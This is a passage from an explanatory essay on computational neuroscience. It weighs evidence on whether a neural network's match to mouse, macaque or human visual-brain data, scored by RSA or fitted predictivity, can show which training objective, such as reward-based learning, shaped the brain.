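|---|---|---|---|
| Winning network | 17.8 million | 1,140,000 | 0.1517 |
| Same design | 17.8 million | 200,000 | 0.1507 |
| Same design | 17.8 million | 200,000 | 0.1470 |
| Same design | 17.8 million | 60,000 | 0.1467 |
| Small network | 1.4 million | 500,000 | 0.1451 |

These scores are weak evidence for Pham and colleagues' conclusion that a larger network matches the brain better. The two entries with about 200,000 training steps share a design but differ by 0.0037, more than half the gap between the winner and the small network. Training length made little difference, since the winning design had nearly reached its final score after 60,000 steps. Without a score for an untrained network, it is unclear how much of the match depends on training.

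The scores are also low. A correlation of 0.15 means that a network explains about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity. (Pham and colleagues call the score R², which would make it 15%, but the organizers define it as a correlation.) Noise in the recordings probably lowers the scores, because the organizers' formula does not correct for it. Since all the entrants used reinforcement learning, the contest can't show whether training with that objective produces a better match to the mouse than training with others.

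A newer paper, *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* (Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues, 2026), did compare objectives during active behavior, though in people. Five participants each played Super Mario Bros. in a brain scanner for about 15 hours. The researchers trained networks of the same design on frames from the game, using three objectives. One network learned to play for reward, others learned to predict a participant's button presses, and another learned to reproduce the features of an image classifier.

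The reward-trained network predicted brain activity best, followed by the networks that imitated players, the vision network and an untrained one. This order held for nearly all participants and layers, but the objectives differed by less than 1% of the variance, and the untrained network came close to the best. All the networks predicted much the same brain regions well. Their predictions were much worse on two game levels that the researchers had held back from training. The reward-trained network still did best on average, and the untrained one came second.

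Paugam and colleagues suspect that the differences are small partly because the game reuses a limited set of images, so even random filters can pick out an event such as a jump. More varied scenes might produce clearer differences between the objectives.

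## What a match with brain data says about the training objective

If an agent trained with reward matches mouse visual cortex better than other networks do, one might conclude that learning from reward helped shape that cortex. Neuroscientists have reasoned this way about other objectives. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, quote a team who found that human brain recordings resembled a network that classifies objects, and who concluded that the brain's visual hierarchy emerges "as the result of task constraints of object categorization".

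The argument runs as follows:

1. Networks trained on different objectives develop different representations.
2. The representations in a certain brain area are most like those of networks trained on one particular objective.
3. Therefore that objective, or something like it, probably helped shape the brain area, either through evolution or through the animal's own learning.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that nothing else about those networks explains the resemblance.

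### Different objectives can lead to similar representations

Lindsay and colleagues found large differences between networks with different objectives, especially in later layers. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, found much smaller ones. They studied the primate ventral stream, the series of visual areas running from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT. Neuroscientists usually say its function is to recognize objects, and its leading models are networks that classify objects. Xie and colleagues asked whether networks trained to locate objects would match the ventral stream as well as networks trained to classify them.

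They used a 3D graphics engine to generate up to 100 million images, each showing one object in a random position and pose against a random background. The engine recorded every object's category, distance, position and rotation, so the same images could serve many objectives. Xie and colleagues then trained networks of one design, ResNet-50, to predict different targets. They scored the networks on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that measures how well a network predicts neural responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages over the four areas:

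| What the network learned to predict | Outputs | Training images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the object | 1 | Computer-generated | 0.399 |
| Object category | 117 | Computer-generated | 0.412 |
| All spatial and object targets together | 674 | Computer-generated | 0.411 |
| ImageNet category | 1,000 | Photographs | 0.430 |

A network that learned to predict a single number did 97% as well as one that learned to predict everything.

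Networks with equal scores might still have different representations that predict different parts of the neural data. To check, Xie and colleagues compared the networks directly with centered kernel alignment, the second measure in the preprint. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets often differed no more than copies of one network with different starting weights. They diverged only in the last few layers. Combining several targets also did little to improve the match with the neural data, though it should have helped if each target had added something different.

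One reason for the similarity seems to be that a network learns about things it doesn't have to predict. Xie and colleagues trained two groups of networks on the same spatial target, one with little variety in the objects and the other with the full variety. A linear readout could identify object categories better from the middle layers of the second group, although neither group had learned to predict categories. Similarly, networks that classified objects represented position better in their middle layers when position varied more, but they discarded more of that information in their last two layers.

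These results weaken the well-known argument that evolution or learning optimized the ventral stream for object recognition. Many researchers inferred this because networks that recognize objects better also match the ventral stream better. But Xie and colleagues found that the match also improves as networks get better at estimating distance, position or rotation. By the same reasoning, the ventral stream would be optimized for each of those tasks too.

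The study provides less evidence about reward, because all of its networks used supervised learning and none had to act. The preprint's agent differed most from the other networks in the earlier layers, R1 to R3, where the results from Xie and colleagues would suggest agreement. Either reward affects representations much more than a change of label does, or some other feature of the agent's training caused the difference.

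The objective may also matter more for IT, the last of the four areas. On five additional IT benchmarks, the networks with spatial targets did significantly worse than the object classifiers on two and better on one. These three benchmarks used natural photographs, which none of the networks had seen in training.

### High RSA scores can be misleading

Two systems can treat the same pairs of images as alike for different reasons, and an RSA score doesn't distinguish between those reasons. Dujmović and colleagues illustrate this with one system that represents how surfaces reflect light and another that represents shape. In the invented numbers below, the first system represents only how shiny an object is and the second only how round it is. The dissimilarity of two objects is the difference between their ratings.

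| Test set | Pair | Shininess | Roundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Balloon and light bulb | 1 | 2 |
| A | Balloon and dog | 8 | 8 |
| A | Light bulb and dog | 7 | 6 |
| B | Balloon and orange | 6 | 1 |
| B | Balloon and trumpet | 1 | 9 |
| B | Orange and trumpet | 5 | 8 |

In set A, both systems put the three pairs in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. A researcher who used only these objects might conclude that the systems work the same way. In set B, the same two systems put the pairs in opposite orders, so the correlation is −1.

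Dujmović and colleagues showed that this can happen with real brain data. They took images that other researchers had shown to macaques while recording from IT, and added a small patch to each one. The patch's position indicated the object's category, and they chose the positions so that categories with similar neural responses had patches close together. A network trained on these images relied entirely on the patch and performed at chance without it. Yet its RSA score with macaque IT was as high as that of a network that had learned to recognize the objects normally. When the patches' positions did not follow the neural data, the score was significantly lower.

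Real photographs don't contain cues designed to imitate a brain, so Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment in which they positioned the cue without using brain data. They used human recordings and images from six categories, and the cue was a single pixel. They placed the pixels for related categories near each other, with faces closer to bodies than to inanimate objects. The network that relied on this pixel matched human IT as well as a normal network did. Colors and textures may also be more alike in related categories, so they could inflate RSA scores in a similar way. Dujmović and colleagues did not identify a feature that has done so in earlier studies.

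The experiments are stronger evidence about what a network uses in an image than about its objective. The patch-reading network and the normal one both learned to classify objects, so inferring that objective from their high scores would have been correct. The low scores are a bigger problem for this kind of inference. Networks with the same objective matched the brain well or badly depending on where the patches were, so a poor match doesn't rule an objective out.

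Dujmović and colleagues discuss a defense of RSA based on the philosophical view that a representation consists of its pattern of similarities. On this view, two systems with the same pattern have the same representation by definition. Some neuroscientists add that later brain areas may depend on this pattern rather than on which neurons carry the information. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the pattern still changes with the test images. They still recommend RSA for testing specific hypotheses, such as whether brightness drives the responses. It would be useful to repeat the mouse comparison with a very different set of images and see whether the same networks match the brain data best.

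### Flexible fitting can favor the wrong network

Lindsay and colleagues used RSA without fitting anything to the brain data, whereas the neural predictivity scores of Nayebi and colleagues and the Mouse vs. AI competition do require fitting. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether such fitting can identify the right network when that network is already known.

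Avitan and Golan used human judgments rather than neural recordings. In an existing dataset of about 4.5 million trials, people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted each of 20 vision networks to these choices, then used one network at a time to generate artificial choices with as much randomness as people show. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted new choices. If the method works, the best predictor should be the network that generated the data.

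With 4.2 million training trials, the method picked the right network less than 80% of the time. With 100,000 trials, which is closer to the size of a typical experiment, it did so less than half the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method did better than chance, but its errors were not random. It repeatedly picked one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, for data that other networks had generated.

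Avitan and Golan also asked whether the best-fitting network at least had the right kind of objective. They expanded the set to 30 networks and grouped them by supervised, unsupervised and image–text training, where a network learns to match pictures with captions. The best-fitting network came from the right group 73.7% of the time. If the result carried over to brain recordings, a researcher who inferred the kind of objective from the best-fitting network would be wrong about a quarter of the time, even with millions of trials. Brain recordings also pose a harder problem, because the true source was always among the candidates in this test, while a brain area's representations may come from an objective that no one has yet tried on a network.

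Fitting causes errors because it moves each network's representations toward the human pattern of similarities, which can hide the differences a researcher wants to detect. Networks were harder to identify as the source if fitting had changed their representations a lot, or if those representations had high dimensionality afterward. If the same is true of neural data, a brain area that resembles the high-dimensional agent might be especially hard to match to it.

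There are still good reasons to fit a mapping, since even a network that processes images much as people do is unlikely to weight every feature as they do, and people differ from one another. When Avitan and Golan restricted the fitting, they could identify the source more reliably, but the networks predicted human choices less well. They suggest testing with images on which the networks disagree, and limiting the mapping to the kinds of differences found between individuals. Nayebi and colleagues took a step toward such a limit by choosing a mapping that works well from mouse to mouse.

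Avitan and Golan caution that their results can't show how severe the problem is for neural data, which contain many continuous measurements rather than one choice per trial. They also cite earlier work in which RSA without fitting correctly told brain areas apart in realistic brain-imaging data. That supports the preprint's choice of measure, though telling brain areas apart is a different task from identifying a training objective.

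### Other causes of a match

Even a network that truly resembles a brain area may do so for reasons other than its objective. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised network, keeping the objective fixed and varying other factors. They then fitted a linear mapping from each version to the brain activity of people looking at pictures. The scores below are low because they are correlations averaged across the whole brain. The largest network reached 0.45 in the best-predicted location.

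| Network | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Training mattered more than size. The largest network, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.03 before training and 0.09 after. The kind of image also mattered. Raugel and colleagues trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, and the one trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain better than those trained on satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three improved with training, so even images of things that brains did not evolve to see can produce some resemblance.

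The amount of training also affected which brain areas a network matched. The match to early visual areas such as V1 reached half its final score sooner than the match to areas in the prefrontal cortex. A network with too little training could therefore look like a good model of early areas and a poor model of later ones, whatever its objective. Since all these networks had the same objective, the study can't show whether objectives matter more or less than these other factors.

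The preprint avoids some of these problems, since neither size nor image type can explain why some of its networks matched the mouse brain data better. The amount of training is harder to rule out for the agent because its weights came from an earlier project.

The other early comparison that included reward, by Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, shows how much the results depend on the images and the brain area. They trained six agents on different tasks in the shooting game *Doom* and two supervised networks on different image collections, all with nearly the same small architecture. They then used each network to predict recordings from macaques.

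In V1 and V2, two of the six agents matched the brain data about as well as the better of the two supervised networks. In V4 and IT, both supervised networks matched it better than all six agents. One could infer that reward is a plausible objective for early areas and object recognition for later ones. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the later areas, which is that IT separates objects by category and their agents may not have needed to.

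But the match also depended on the training images, even between two supervised networks with the same kind of objective. One learned from a mixture of objects and textures, which the researchers had chosen to resemble the test images, and it scored highest in all four areas. The other learned only from small photographs of objects. It came second in V4 and IT but did worse than an untrained network in V1 and V2, where the test images were textures.

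Among the agents, one that had to defend a position against monsters matched V1 and IT much better than one with a simpler shooting task. "Reinforcement learning" is therefore too broad a description of what might have shaped a brain area, because the rewarded task matters as well. This is a reason for caution about generalizing from the virtual rodent's four tasks.

### Lindsay's view of these comparisons

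Lindsay and colleagues write that the agent's match with the mouse visual system "should spur more investigation" into how reward-based learning and the planning of actions shape that system, but they do not claim that their results show how it learned. They also warn about studying a module in isolation, a common practice in neuroscience, because in one test the agent's encoder was of little use for predicting the agent's next movement. They argue that understanding the encoder would require tracing its effects on the rest of the agent, particularly on the slower activity of the recurrent layers. The same problem affects inferring a training objective from a match with brain data, because a score for the encoder alone leaves out the system it was trained to support.

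In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists rarely check whether their standard analyses lead to correct explanations. She writes that complex systems are hard to understand, "but they are easy to find stories in". Artificial networks are a good place to test these analyses because researchers can observe every unit and change anything.

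Lindsay's proposed test has four possible outcomes. An analysis may produce nothing interpretable, an interpretation too vague to act on, a specific idea for an experiment, or an idea that the experiment then confirms. For example, an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits might separate activity about the digit from activity about noise in the image. If the analysis is right, removing the noise-related activity should make the network more accurate.

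Lindsay lists RSA among the tools to test, and she cites a study of recurrent networks in which the pattern of similarities depended partly on features unrelated to the networks' function. By her standard, the mouse comparison has produced a hypothesis that still needs to be confirmed by experiment. One such experiment might change what young mice are rewarded for, then check whether their visual cortex changes in the same way as the agent's encoder when its reward is changed to match.

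She is also wary of inferring a unit's function from what it responds to. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes how her team found units that responded only to certain objects but had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. The highly selective units behind the agent's sparse activity may likewise be less important to its behavior than they look.

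Lindsay still defends using networks to study brains. According to The Transmitter, she co-wrote a 2019 paper with many others that urged neuroscientists to explain brain function through network architecture and learning algorithms rather than fine biological detail. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), which she also co-wrote, defends the approach more broadly. It argues that researchers should judge the approach by whether it keeps producing new insights, not by whether any current network is a correct model of the brain. It presents networks as a language for stating hypotheses, including hypotheses about objectives, precisely enough to test.

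Doerig and colleagues draw on a point that the physicist Pierre Duhem made in 1906. A theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, any of those assumptions may be wrong. They give the example of astronomers who saw planets stray from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, but kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Similarly, if a reward-trained network matched mouse visual cortex badly, the fault could lie with its architecture, images or tasks, and reward might still have shaped the mouse's vision.
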